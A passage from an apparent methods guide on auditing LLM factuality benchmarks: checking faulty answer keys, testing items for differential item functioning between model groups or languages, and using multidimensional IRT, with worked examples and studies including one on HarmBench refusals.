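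The chance that a flagged key is wrong depends on how carefully the benchmark was built. Experts reviewed the keys in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* and edited 93% of the questions before approving them. Of the ten questions that models failed most often, only one had an outright error, an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Another was ambiguous, two required a document that the models did not have, and one concerned a court ruling that was probably too recent to be in their training data. By contrast, Land and Bikel found no clearly correct key among their 27 unanimous failures. None of their seven benchmarks was built around misconceptions, so the 95% precision may not carry over to TruthfulQA, where many of the flagged answers could be real confabulations.

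Asking more models doesn't solve the problem. In the Colombian study, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the multiple-choice questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 review 100 GSM8K questions, and it identified the invalid ones with 98% precision. But 93% of the faults were in the grading, and the questions were easy for such a model. The result therefore gives little reason to trust a model's review of a question about a misconception that the model may itself repeat.

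Evidence that a question is faulty has to come from outside the models. Land and Bikel traced one question, about the path of a hawk's falling prey, to its original source, where the answer was 209.1 metres. A later benchmark had changed the key to 198.7 when it made the problem multiple-choice. For the tongue question, a reviewer could consult a physiology textbook. Ideally, an expert would answer before seeing the key or the models' choices, so that neither influences the judgement.

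Expert review doesn't settle every case either. In Gema and colleagues' study, annotators agreed perfectly on whether formal logic questions contained errors (Cohen's kappa of 1.0), but they agreed less on virology questions (0.67). A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. Reputable sources contradicted each other on a question about perceived corruption in Ethiopia's political parties.

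### Keep, correct or remove

Zhai and colleagues sorted the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam into three groups. They kept 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and set 689 aside as uncertain, with a note on the expertise needed to resolve each one. A tester building a failure map could use a similar rule:

| Result of the check | Action |
|---|---|
| The source and an independent expert confirm the key | Keep the question, even if every model fails it |
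| The question is sound but the key is wrong or incomplete | Correct the key and regrade the stored answers |
| The wording is faulty but repairable | Rewrite the question and put it to all the models again |
| There is no single answer, material is missing, or experts can't agree | Remove the question and report how many were removed in each domain |

The tester should also check a random sample of the unflagged questions. If the key for the tongue question were "the tip", the strong models would all pass. Neither method would flag the question, and 50 confabulations would count as correct answers.

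The choice between these actions can change a domain's score considerably. Suppose a model that never abstains gets 60 of 100 pharmacology questions right. The indicator flags 20 questions, all of which the model failed. Reviewers find that ten have correct keys, two have no single answer and eight have wrong keys. The model gave the true answer to all of those eight.

| Treatment of the 20 flagged questions | Right | Questions | Accuracy | Confabulation rate |
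|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them all as they are | 60 | 100 | 60% | 40% |
| Remove them all | 60 | 80 | 75% | 25% |
| Correct eight, remove two, keep ten | 68 | 98 | 69% | 31% |

Removing all 20 questions would hide ten real confabulations, including any that the strong models share. If all 20 keys had been correct, the model's true accuracy would have been 60%. If all 20 had been wrong and the model had known every answer, its true accuracy would have been 80%. The response matrix is the same in each case. After any of these changes, the analyst has to refit the curve because the estimates of question difficulty and model ability will shift.

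Removing faulty questions also leaves fewer on which to base a conclusion. In virology, Gema and colleagues had only 43 sound questions left out of 100, so each answer counted for more than two percentage points. On those 43, the largest Llama 3.1 model rose from sixteenth place to joint first with 40 right answers (93%). With 39, it would have been level with the models in fifth place.

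## Testing single questions for differential item functioning

A question with a correct answer key can still be easier for one group of models than for another group of the same ability. For instance, a law question that asks for an exact section number may favour models trained heavily on statutes.

Psychometricians find such questions by testing each item for differential item functioning (DIF). The analyst chooses the groups and a score on which to match them, tests each item for a difference that remains after matching, corrects for the number of tests, and judges whether the remaining differences are large enough to matter.

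### Ability gaps and DIF

The more able of two groups will do better on nearly every item, even when all the items work the same way in both. In their methods review *Differential Item Functioning*, Wallin and Huang (2026) distinguish this difference in ability, called impact, from DIF.

Comparing total scores can be a misleading way to look for differential item functioning (DIF). *Checking Equity* (Martinková, Drabinová and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples. On a 20-question physiology test, 246 men scored 12.70 on average and 405 women scored 11.92. The gap was statistically significant, but three different methods found no item with DIF. In a simulated test, 1,000 men and 1,000 women had exactly the same distribution of total scores, yet the methods correctly flagged two of the 20 items as having DIF.

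DIF can be uniform or non-uniform. With uniform DIF, an item has the same discrimination (a) in both groups but a different difficulty (b), so the same group is more likely to pass at every level of ability. If a = 1 for both groups, but b = 0 for developer A's models and b = 1 for developer B's, then A's models with θ = 0 pass 50% of the time and B's pass 27%.

With non-uniform DIF, the discrimination a differs between groups. Suppose b is 0 for both developers, but a is 2 for A and 1 for B. At θ = 1, A's models pass 88% of the time and B's 73%. At θ = −1, the order reverses, with 12% for A and 27% for B. The two differences can cancel out when averaged over all the models, so a test for uniform DIF may miss them.

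### Choosing groups and a matching score

The groups can be developers, successive generations of models, languages, or people and models. For example, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) compared students with chatbots in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*. The analyst should choose the groups before looking at the answers, because some way of dividing the models will always produce a difference by chance.

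The simplest matching score is the total number of right answers. Many analysts instead use the rest score, which leaves out the item being tested so that it can't affect how models are matched. But if other items also have DIF, models with equal scores don't have equal ability. Wallin and Huang add that if items differ in discrimination, matching on total scores can produce apparent DIF when the groups differ in ability.

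The subjects covered by the matching score also affect what the test can find. If an analyst matches models on their score across all subjects, a general weakness in law among one developer's models will appear as DIF on many law questions. If the analyst matches them on their law score instead, the test no longer picks up the general weakness and flags only questions that are unusual within law.

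Matching also requires the groups to overlap in ability. Zeinfeld and colleagues dropped students whose scores fell in ranges that contained no chatbots. Exact matching is impossible with only a few dozen models, so the analyst has to sort them into a few broad ability bands.

### The Mantel-Haenszel test by hand

The Mantel-Haenszel test compares the two groups within each ability band and then combines the results across bands. In this invented example, 25 models from developer A and 20 from developer B answer one question.

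| Ability band | A right | A wrong | B right | B wrong | A right × B wrong / N | A wrong × B right / N | A right, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (N = 14) | 3 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1.071 | 0.357 | 2.3 |
| Middle (N = 16) | 6 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1.875 | 0.375 | 4.5 |
| High (N = 15) | 7 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1.400 | 0.267 | 5.9 |
| Total | 16 | 9 | 7 | 13 | 4.346 | 0.999 | 12.7 |

N is the number of models in the band. The common odds ratio is the first sum of products divided by the second:

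4.346 / 0.999 ≈ 4.35

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no DIF. With an odds ratio of 4.35, a model from A has about an 81% chance of passing when a model from B with the same ability has a 50% chance. The odds ratios within the bands are 3.0, 5.0 and 5.25, so A has the advantage in every band.

The Educational Testing Service (ETS) converts the odds ratio to its delta scale by multiplying its natural logarithm by −2.35. For this item, delta is −2.35 × ln(4.35), or about −3.5, and the minus sign means the item is harder for B's models. Zeinfeld and colleagues express the ETS size categories as odds ratios. A ratio below 1.5 in either direction is negligible, 1.5 to 2 is moderate, and 2 or more is large. This item's ratio of 4.35 is far into the large range.

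The significance test compares the number of A's right answers with the number expected if there were no DIF. In the low band, 4 of the 14 models passed, so A's 8 models should have about 8 × 4/14 = 2.3 passes. Over all three bands, A should have 12.65 and has 16. The variance of that total is 2.59, from a standard formula that uses the sizes of the groups and the numbers of right and wrong answers in each band. The test statistic, with the usual correction of 0.5 for treating whole numbers as continuous, is

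(|16 − 12.65| − 0.5)² / 2.59 ≈ 3.1

For a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, this gives p ≈ 0.08, which is not significant at the 5% level. Without the correction, the statistic would be 4.3 and p about 0.04. An approximate 95% interval for the odds ratio, also without the correction, runs from 1.1 to 17, so the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

The full ETS rule accounts for this uncertainty. Martinková and colleagues explain that an item belongs in the top category only if its delta is also significantly greater than 1 in absolute value. This item's delta has a standard error of about 1.7, so it is only 1.5 standard errors beyond that limit. A sample of 45 models gives us reason to suspect the item but is too small to confirm the suspicion.

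### Logistic regression and curves for each group

Logistic regression uses the matching score directly instead of dividing it into bands. For each item, the analyst fits

log-odds of passing = β₀ + β₁S + β₂G + β₃SG

where S is the matching score and G is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. The analyst first fits the item with S alone, then adds the group term, then the product of group and score. A significant improvement at the second step indicates uniform DIF, and at the third, non-uniform DIF. Martinková and colleagues note that the Mantel-Haenszel test copes better with very small samples but can't always detect non-uniform DIF.

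Tests based on item response theory fit a curve to each group's responses to the item and compare the curves. A Wald test divides the difference between the groups' parameters by its standard error. A likelihood-ratio test checks whether separate curves fit much better than a shared one. Raju's test measures the area between the curves.

These tests match on an estimated ability instead of a raw total, but they need more test-takers. With 100 independent models in each group, a 1-unit difference in difficulty is about 3.2 standard errors. With the 25 and 20 models of the invented example, it is about 1.5.

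### Anchors and the common scale

Before comparing the curves, the analyst has to put both groups on one ability scale, but the responses alone can't determine that scale. Lyu, Wang and Xu (2025) explain in *Detecting Differential Item Functioning across Multiple Groups Using Group Pairwise Penalty* that the same responses could occur if one group is less able and no item has DIF, or if the groups are equally able and every item favours the same group.

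To separate differential item functioning from a difference in ability, the analyst uses anchor items, which are assumed to behave alike in both groups. If that assumption is wrong, the analyst can misjudge the other items. In an example from Wallin and Huang, two of five items are easier for one group than for a comparison group of the same ability. The table shows the advantage on each item and how it changes when the analyst mistakenly uses item 5 as the anchor.

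| | True value | Value with item 5 as anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage on item 1 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Advantage on item 2 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Advantage on item 3 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Advantage on item 4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Advantage on item 5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Change in the group's estimated mean ability | – | +0.8 |

The group now looks more able than it is, three items without DIF look biased against it, and the item with the most DIF looks as if it has none. The correct and mistaken versions predict exactly the same answers, so no check of fit can reveal the mistake.

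One remedy is purification, in which the analyst starts with all items as anchors, tests them, drops the flagged ones, and repeats until the set stops changing. The final set can still be wrong. Another remedy is to choose the scale that minimises the sum of the absolute differences. When all items discriminate equally, this sets the median difference to zero. In the example, the median is 0, so the method gives the correct result. If three of the five items favoured the group, the median would be above zero and the method would fail.

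This limit matters for confabulation because benchmarks don't cover subjects evenly. If 60% of the questions are medical and a developer's models are weak in medicine, the median question is medical. The method would then use the medical weakness as its baseline and report DIF in the developer's favour on most other questions. An analyst can reduce the risk by choosing anchors from every domain and repeating the test with different sets of anchors.

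When there are many developers, choosing one as the reference group causes a further problem. An analyst who compares every other developer with OpenAI, for example, never directly compares Anthropic with Google. Lyu and colleagues instead estimate all groups together and penalize the differences between every pair of groups, which pushes small differences to zero. In their simulations, this method identified items with DIF more accurately than existing methods, even with several small groups.

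### Many tests and small effects

If a benchmark of 400 items had no DIF at all, testing each one at the 5% level would still flag about 20. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05/400, the next with 2 × 0.05/400 and so on, and flags every item up to the last one that falls below its limit. This keeps the expected share of flagged items that are false positives to 5%. Stewart and colleagues used the Mantel-Haenszel test on 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models in three ability bands, with a stricter cut-off. They simulated 5,000 response matrices without DIF and flagged only items whose statistic was larger than the highest item statistic in 95% of the simulations.

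Such corrections make small samples even less useful. A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0005 for 100 items. The invented item would have a p-value of about 0.0005, just low enough, if there were three times as many models (135) in the same proportions. Many benchmarks have results for about 135 models, but few have that many from just two developers, and those models would not be independent.

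Small differences in the same direction add up, so an effect can matter even when its p-value is large. Suppose 100 law questions are each 0.2 units harder for one developer's models, which have about an even chance of answering each one correctly. Each model would then get about five fewer questions right, though no single question would come close to significance. Differences in opposite directions can cancel in the total, but Wallin and Huang point out that they may still matter for particular content areas.

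A flagged item may still be worth keeping. Martinková and colleagues describe a Czech medical school entrance exam in which women did better on a question about childhood illnesses than men with the same total score. Reviewers attributed this to women spending more time with children, and kept the question because doctors need the knowledge. Similarly, a question about a recent drug approval may favour models with newer training data. In a benchmark of current medicine, that would be a reason to keep the question, because the difference in knowledge would be real.

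### Questions that change difficulty in translation

Dhar and colleagues tested for DIF between language versions of the same questions. They ran about 100 open models, each with fewer than 20 billion parameters, on two translated benchmarks. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and their version of Global MMLU has 400 questions in seven languages. The same models answered every version, so the groups being compared are languages rather than different sets of models.

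They fitted a one-parameter curve for each language, and for each domain within Global MMLU. Their anchors were the quarter of the items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages. They used these anchors to put each language on the English scale, then tested whether each remaining item was still harder or easier than in English, with a Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM items and 31.8% of the tested MMLU items showed DIF relative to English. In MMLU, the rate ranged from 21% for Spanish to 69% for Swahili. If a model had a 50% chance of answering an item correctly, the typical shift in difficulty across both benchmarks would change that chance by about 22 percentage points, or about 38 points for flagged items. A model that fails a flagged item in Swahili may have failed because of the translation, not because it lacks the knowledge to answer.

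The percentages exclude the anchors. In MGSM, only 187 of the 250 problems were tested, so if the anchors have no DIF, the share with DIF across the whole benchmark is about 36%. The choice of anchors is also open to question. Very easy and very hard items tend to keep their ranks because they can move in only one direction, and their difficulty estimates are the least precise. In an appendix, Dhar and colleagues call matching on ability "ill-defined" here because language affects a model's overall performance. The anchors solve that problem only if translation left them unchanged.

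Items in science and medicine kept their order of difficulty across languages better than items in other domains, yet science, technology, engineering and mathematics had the highest DIF rate, 45%, compared with 24% in the humanities. Differences in statistical power may explain this. When nearly all models pass a question, its difficulty is hard to estimate and a shift is hard to detect, so a domain full of easy questions can seem almost free of DIF.

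Difficulty was nevertheless much more stable across languages than discrimination. Under the two-parameter curve, the rank correlation between pairs of languages on MGSM averaged 0.48 for difficulty but only 0.10 for discrimination. Noise can't explain the whole gap, since discrimination estimates from two halves of the models agreed much better within a single language. Dhar and colleagues therefore tested only for shifts in difficulty, and non-uniform DIF between languages remains unexamined. An analyst who builds a failure map in a new language should at least re-estimate the discriminations.

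### Students and chatbots

Zeinfeld and colleagues used two multiple-choice tests: a high-school chemistry test with 22 questions and 931 students, and the quantitative section of a university entrance exam with 40 questions and over 4,800 test-takers. They gave both tests to six chatbots, an older and a newer model from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ran each one 20 times. They then kept ten students for every chatbot response.

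The analysis used both the Mantel-Haenszel test and logistic regression, matching on the rest score (the score on all the other items). An item counted as showing differential item functioning only if the result was significant at the 5% level and met a minimum effect size. For logistic regression, adding the group terms had to raise McFadden's R², a measure of fit, by at least 0.035.

The Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 17 of the chemistry questions and 29 of the entrance exam questions, while logistic regression flagged 10 in each set. On one chemistry question about concentrations, 43% of students and 92% of chatbot responses were correct. On another, which required matching labels to diagrams of solutions, 97% of students and 67% of chatbot responses were correct.

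Zeinfeld and colleagues repeated the tests 50 times with randomly chosen students in place of the chatbots, so that any flag would be false. Logistic regression flagged no entrance exam questions in any of these runs. In chemistry, three questions had false-positive rates above 10%, and all three correlated weakly with the rest of the test (item-rest correlations of 0.11 or less). The researchers therefore recommend logistic regression on questions with an item-rest correlation of at least 0.20.

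They also concluded that Mantel-Haenszel was too noisy, because it flagged many items once or twice and a few up to five times. But a test at the 5% level should flag an item about 2.5 times in 50 runs by chance, so these counts are roughly what a sound test would produce. Logistic regression may have flagged items less often mainly because its minimum effect size was harder to reach.

Both methods flagged the same 20 questions, ten in each test, but the published tables disagree on all 20 about whether the question favours chatbots or students. This is a more serious problem, and it looks like a coding error. The raw chemistry scores suggest that the logistic regression table is right, since chatbots did far better than students on the questions it lists as favouring chatbots.

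The chatbot sample is also smaller than it seems. The 120 responses to each test come from six models, and repeated runs of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The check with random students can't detect this problem, because students answer independently. The flags therefore apply to these six chatbots, and other models may have trouble with different questions.

Two chemistry experts reviewed the questions flagged by logistic regression. They concluded that chatbots did relatively well where formal rules apply and where students often hold misconceptions, and relatively badly on diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations. The experts knew which group each question favoured and did not review unflagged questions for comparison, so their explanations are best read as hypotheses.

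### A test by topic on factual questions

No published study appears to have tested a factuality benchmark for DIF by topic. The closest is *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026), which compared five model families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi) on five benchmarks, including MMLU. Zheng and Yang used published answers from between 1,823 and 5,000 models per benchmark. They split the models into two halves, keeping each account's models in the same half, and estimated each item's DIF separately in each half.

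Of the items with the most DIF in one half, 31% to 39% were also among the top fifth in the other, compared with 20% expected by chance. DIF recurred more consistently for whole subjects and tasks. When Zheng and Yang picked the subjects and tasks with the most extreme family effects in one half, the effects had the same direction in the other half in 58 of 60 checks. Different accounts often publish variants of the same base model, so this may be because variants inherit the strengths and weaknesses of their base, and it doesn't show that a new generation of the family would have them too.

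DIF also affected comparisons between models with similar scores. Zheng and Yang scored the models again on the half of the items with the least DIF. On four of the five benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the model pairs from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other switched order. That was 17 to 29 percentage points more than with random halves of similar composition, although the overall rankings barely changed. Zheng and Yang could not explain what set the high-DIF items apart. Two language models labelled the content of 250 such items and 250 matched controls without being told which were which, and no feature reliably distinguished the two groups.

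These benchmarks consist mainly of questions with fixed answer options and give no credit for abstaining. A study of confabulation would need to run two tests under one fixed prompt, one for each step of the item response tree. The first would check whether models from different developers are equally likely to answer a question after matching them on their tendency to answer. The second would check whether their answers are equally likely to be right after matching them on accuracy when they answer. If one developer's models had as much medical knowledge as their rivals but guessed more often when they lacked the answer, only the first test would detect the difference.

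Testing one question at a time would take too many models. With two equal groups and a pass rate of one half, about 400 independent models would give a 50% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 after a Bonferroni correction for 100 items. Testing all the questions on a topic together would be more practical. SIBTEST, another method that Wallin and Huang review, can do this by comparing matched groups on their total score for a set of items. The matching score should come from other topics, so that a weakness in the tested topic doesn't affect the matching and go undetected.

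Even then, only large differences would be detectable. Topics in the revised AA-Omniscience have 71 questions on average. For a topic of that size, with 25 models from one developer and 20 from another as before, the standard error of the gap between the developers is nearly 3 percentage points if the models within each group also differ from one another in the topic by about 0.3 units of ability. To be significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 42 topics, the gap would have to be about 9 points, and more if the models are related.

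The analyst should repeat the test within each type of answer and on model families left out of the original analysis. Subject experts should then review the flagged questions, mixed with unflagged ones, without knowing which group each question favours. A study of AA-Omniscience would need the full set of answers from Artificial Analysis, because the public sample is too small to give results by topic.

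## Telling a topic weakness from a second ability

Suppose such a study found that dozens of medical questions were harder for one developer's models than for a rival's models with the same score on the other topics. General difficulty can't explain this, because a hard question is hard for both groups. DIF can therefore separate a topic-specific failure from a hard topic, but it doesn't identify what the models lack. If most of the flagged questions ask for a dose or a number of patients, the models may know medicine well and be bad at recalling exact numbers. They would then also invent dates in history and section numbers in law, and a deployer who replaced the model only for medical work would still get those errors.

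To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs multidimensional item response theory, which gives each model several abilities instead of one.

### How a second ability produces DIF

With two abilities, the log-odds of passing a question are

log-odds = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d

Here θ₁ might be general factual knowledge and θ₂ the recall of exact numbers. Each ability has its own discrimination, a₁ or a₂, and the question has a single difficulty, d. Because the terms are added together, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in the other. *Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective* (Ackerman and Ma, 2024) gives the example of a question with both discriminations at 1 and d at 0. Test-takers with abilities of (2, −2), (0, 0) and (−2, 2) all have a 50% chance of answering it correctly.

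Now take one model from developer A and one from developer B with the same θ₁. The terms a₁θ₁ and d are equal for both and cancel out, so the log-odds differ by

a₂ × (θ₂ of A's model − θ₂ of B's model)

If a₂ is 0.8 and the groups differ by 1 in θ₂, their log-odds of passing differ by 0.8. When a model in group B has a 50% chance of passing, the matching model in group A has a chance of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)), or 69%. The odds ratio is 2.2, which the Educational Testing Service classes as large, even though the question has the same a₁, a₂ and d for every model. If θ₂ also varies within each group with a standard deviation of 1, the group averages are slightly closer, at about 67% and 50%.

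DIF arises this way only if the question draws on θ₂ and the groups still differ in θ₂ after matching. Ackerman and Ma, who trace the idea to several papers from 1988 to 1993, describe a mathematics test with story problems at a fourth-grade reading level. A fourth-grader may fail them because of weak reading or weak mathematics. Among fifth-graders who all read well, the same problems mostly measure mathematics. How many abilities a benchmark measures therefore depends partly on which models take it.

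A topic weakness fits the same formula. In that case θ₂ is knowledge of the topic beyond what general knowledge predicts, and a₂ is above zero only for that topic's questions. To tell the two cases apart, an analyst has to look at which questions share the second ability. The table shows the chance that a model from B passes when an equally knowledgeable model from A has a 69% chance.

| Question | B is weak in medicine | B is weak at exact numbers |
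|---|---|---|
| Medical, asks for a name | 50% | 69% |
| Medical, asks for a number | 50% | 50% |
| Historical, asks for a name | 69% | 69% |
| Historical, asks for a number | 69% | 50% |

If every medical question asked for a number and every historical question for a name, a weakness in medicine would predict the same results as a weakness in recalling numbers. No statistical method could then distinguish the two explanations, so the benchmark has to include both kinds of answer in each topic.

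### The gap that matching leaves

Groups that match on one ability can still differ in another. Chen and Jin (2018), in *Applying Logistic Regression to Detect Differential Item Functioning in Multidimensional Data*, give a formula for the difference that remains. If both abilities have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ within each group, it is

remaining gap in θ₂ = (average gap in θ₂) − ρ × (average gap in θ₁)

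Suppose ρ is 0.6. If A's models are on average one unit ahead in both abilities, they are still 0.4 ahead in θ₂ after matching. If they are one unit ahead in θ₁ and level in θ₂, matching leaves them 0.6 behind in θ₂, because it pairs A's ordinary models with B's unusually knowledgeable ones, which tend to be above B's average in θ₂ too. A flag may therefore mean only that a developer's models are worse at the second ability than their general knowledge predicts, even if they are no worse at it on average than the other developer's models.

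Matching test-takers on a total score that mixes the two abilities causes more problems. Chen and Jin describe two test-takers with abilities (θ₁, θ₂) of (−1, 1) and (1, −1), who get about the same total. On a question of average difficulty that depends only on θ₁, with a discrimination of 1, their chances of answering correctly would be 27% and 73%.

Chen and Jin simulated tests that used 20 questions to compute the matching score and checked one more question. When that question measured a single ability and the groups differed in ability, logistic regression with the total score wrongly flagged it far more often than the intended 5%, and the rate rose with larger groups. Chen and Jin recommend matching on both subscores at once, which kept the rate near 5% in every condition.

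Matching on the medical subscore suits a tester who wants to find faulty questions, but it hides a weakness across all of medicine, which a failure map is meant to show. Some of the results that Chen and Jin count as false positives are ones a deployer wants to know about.

The simulations also used far larger groups than language-model studies have. With 250 test-takers per group, matching on both subscores detected a 0.5 shift in difficulty only about half the time.

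### How many abilities does HarmBench measure?

The most thorough use of both analyses on language models concerns refusals rather than facts. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart and colleagues tested whether a HarmBench score measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. They used 81 models' results from HELM Safety, a public Stanford leaderboard. Two language models had graded each reply on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues counted a reply as a pass only if both gave it the top grade. By that rule, 67% of replies passed. On the leaderboard's three other datasets of harmful requests, pass rates were 92% to 94%, which left too little variation to analyse.

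Dropping two items without variation left 398. Of these, 199 are direct harmful requests ("standard" items), 99 place the request in a longer scenario ("contextual"), and 100 ask for copyrighted text. HarmBench also sorts the same items into seven harm domains, including cybercrime, misinformation and, again as a separate group, copyright.

They hid a random fifth of the responses, fitted models with different numbers of abilities to the rest, and predicted the hidden responses, repeating this for five splits. In exploratory fits, every item could depend on every ability, while in confirmatory fits they assigned each item in advance to one ability, according to its type or its harm domain. The last column of the table converts the log-loss into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the fitted model gave to the actual response.

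| Abilities | Assignment of items | Log-loss on hidden responses | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All items together, three-parameter curve | 0.322 | 72% |
| 2 to 10 | Exploratory | 0.282 to 0.287 | 75% |
| 3 | Standard, contextual, copyright | 0.258 | 77% |
| 7 | Harm domain | 0.255 | 77% |

The three-ability model predicted better than the best single-ability model in all five splits, whichever random starting point the program used. The fair comparison is with the best single-ability model's log-loss of 0.322, because the failed two-parameter fit described earlier (0.470) would make the advantage look more than three times as large. One-parameter curves are a useful check because they have no discriminations for the software to misestimate. Their log-loss fell from 0.330 with one ability to 0.263 with three, nearly the same improvement.

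The three abilities are related but distinct. Standard and contextual items correlate at 0.785, while copyright items correlate at only 0.451 with standard items and 0.603 with contextual ones. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing protected text depends mostly on what a model memorized in training, whereas the other items depend on whether it recognizes a harmful request and declines. In the seven-ability model, copyright correlates with the other domains at between 0.34 and 0.64, while those domains mostly correlate with each other at between 0.65 and 0.85.

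To test whether the items other than copyright measure a single ability, Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items and compared a model with one ability to a model with two, one for standard and one for contextual items. The two-ability model had a lower log-loss in all five new splits, averaging 0.278 against 0.293. This reduction of 0.015 is much smaller than the 0.064 found with copyright included. It also comes from two-parameter curves, which the same software had failed to fit to the full set with one ability. Some of the reduction could reflect a slightly worse fit of the single-ability curve, so the evidence for separating copyright is stronger than the evidence for separating standard from contextual items.

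The results also don't show whether the abilities depend on the form of the request or its subject. Sorting requests by three forms predicted almost as well as sorting them by seven subjects, and the gap of 0.003 is smaller than the usual variation between splits. Both schemes separate copyright from the rest, which is probably a large part of why both predict well. Stewart and colleagues prefer the three-ability version because it fits fewer parameters, 1,039 instead of 1,363. A tester who looked only at the seven domains could easily have concluded that HarmBench measures seven topic-specific tendencies.

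Two aspects of this analysis call for caution. Some of the 81 test-takers are close relatives, such as Claude Opus 4 with and without extended thinking, so when one model's answer was hidden from the fit, a near-copy's answer to the same item was often still included. The software also uses variational inference, a fast approximation that has caused problems elsewhere. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared four estimation tools, including variational inference, in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, using 18,000 simulated conditions modelled on six benchmarks. They found that the tools that scale to large benchmarks can give unreliable rankings and item-level results when there are few models or their abilities don't follow a normal distribution. The results for individual items therefore deserve less trust than the broad conclusion that HarmBench measures more than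 one ability, which doesn't rest on any single item.

### Why most of the DIF flags disappeared

Stewart and colleagues ran their Mantel-Haenszel comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic models with three kinds of matching score and checked the results with logistic regression. The strict cut-off allows a 5% chance of even one false flag in a set of tests. The looser one allows a 5% chance for each item, so about 20 of the 398 items would be flagged by chance.

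| Models matched on | Mantel-Haenszel, strict | Logistic regression, strict | Mantel-Haenszel, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 13 | 17 | 94 |
| Score on the item's own type (three scores) | 1 | 2 | 50 |
| Score on the item's own harm domain (seven scores) | 2 | 5 | – |

The stricter count fell from 13 to 1, but the looser count fell only from 94 to 50, which is still more than twice what chance would produce. The excess is in the standard and contextual items. Copyright items had 7 flags, where chance would produce 5. Similarities among models from the same developer may account for some of the excess.

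The 13 flags may come from combining different abilities into one score. Suppose Anthropic's models were better at declining harmful requests in long scenarios and OpenAI's were better at declining to reproduce song lyrics. Models with equal total scores would then differ on both kinds of item, even though each item works the same way for all models with the same abilities. The difference would disappear if the analyst matched models on the ability relevant to each item.

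The other reading is that matching within a domain removes a real difference between the developers from the comparison. In an invented example, developer B's models are 0.7 units weaker in medicine than in other subjects. One medical question is also a full unit harder for them for a separate reason, such as wording they tend to misread. All the questions have a discrimination of 1, and developer A's models have a 50% chance of passing each one.

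| | B's chance, matched on other topics | B's chance, matched on medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary medical question | 33% | 50% |
| Question with the extra problem | 15% | 27% |

Matching on medicine compares B's models with A's models that are equally weak in medicine. B's models still give more wrong medical answers overall, but after matching, only the question with its own problem looks unusual. Matching would also hide the bias of a grader that was too strict with B's style throughout medicine.

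Stewart and colleagues accept that their results can't rule out absorption, because each matching score includes the items under test. The two readings also overlap. According to the derivation, mixing abilities in one score produces flags only if the developers still differ in one of those abilities after matching. So if mixed abilities caused the 13 flags, the developers' models do have different profiles. The disagreement is then over whether to call the difference a flaw in the score or a fact about the models, and for a deployer it is the latter.

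Poor matching could also have produced some of the flags. Stewart and colleagues used the two-parameter curve by default, and its single-ability version fitted badly. The matching could have been poor if they took the overall matching score from that fit.

Two groups of models can differ widely in safety even when no items are flagged for DIF. The comparison between closed and open-weight models produced no flags at the strict cut-off under any matching score, yet the closed models passed 78% of the items on average and the open ones 51%.

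### A rule for reading the two analyses together

A tester looking for weak topics should run each DIF test twice, once matching on a score from the other topics and once on a score from the other questions in the same topic. The two results together suggest what to do next.

| Matched on other topics | Matched within the topic | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many questions favour the same group | Few or no flags | A difference across the whole topic | Compare topic scores, then check whether the difference follows the topic or the type of answer |
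| A few questions stand out | The same few stand out | Something particular to those questions | Send them to subject experts |
| Many flags | Many flags, in both directions | The topic contains more than one ability | Divide the topic and repeat both tests |
| No flags | No flags | No detectable difference | Report how large a difference the test could have missed |

The result in the first row would support a topic weakness, but the tester still has to use the dimension analysis to show that topic is the right label. The tester can fit one model with abilities by topic and another with abilities by answer type, then compare how well they predict hidden responses. If the answer-type model predicts better, the weakness probably isn't in medicine as such. If the two predict equally well, as form and subject nearly did on HarmBench, the tester should report both explanations.

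The HarmBench results fit the first row best, with one reservation. Stewart and colleagues matched on an overall score that includes items of the type being tested, rather than on a score from the other types alone, and this weakens the contrast. Suppose a benchmark has six equally large domains, and a developer's models are 0.7 units weaker in one domain than in the other five. After matching on the total, they will seem only 0.58 units behind in that domain and 0.12 units ahead in each of the others, because the weak domain lowers the score used for matching.

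### Sub-topics in school tests

Psychometricians have long found it hard to explain why particular questions show DIF. In *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, Maeda and Lu (2025) studied 42,180 English and mathematics questions from American state tests for grades 3 to 11. They trained a language model to predict a question's DIF from its text, then estimated how much each word contributed to the prediction. They did this for eight pairs of groups, such as girls and boys, or students learning English and other students. The text explained 4% to 32% of the variation in DIF, with the highest figure for the comparison of girls and boys.

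Many of the influential words named parts of the subject. "Summarize", "narrator" and "inference" were associated with questions that favoured girls, and "rounded", "growth" and "decay" with questions that favoured boys. Maeda and Lu conclude that much of the DIF reflects sub-topics that the test designers meant to include. The words linked to an advantage for girls tended to appear in writing questions, and girls may write better than boys with the same overall score.

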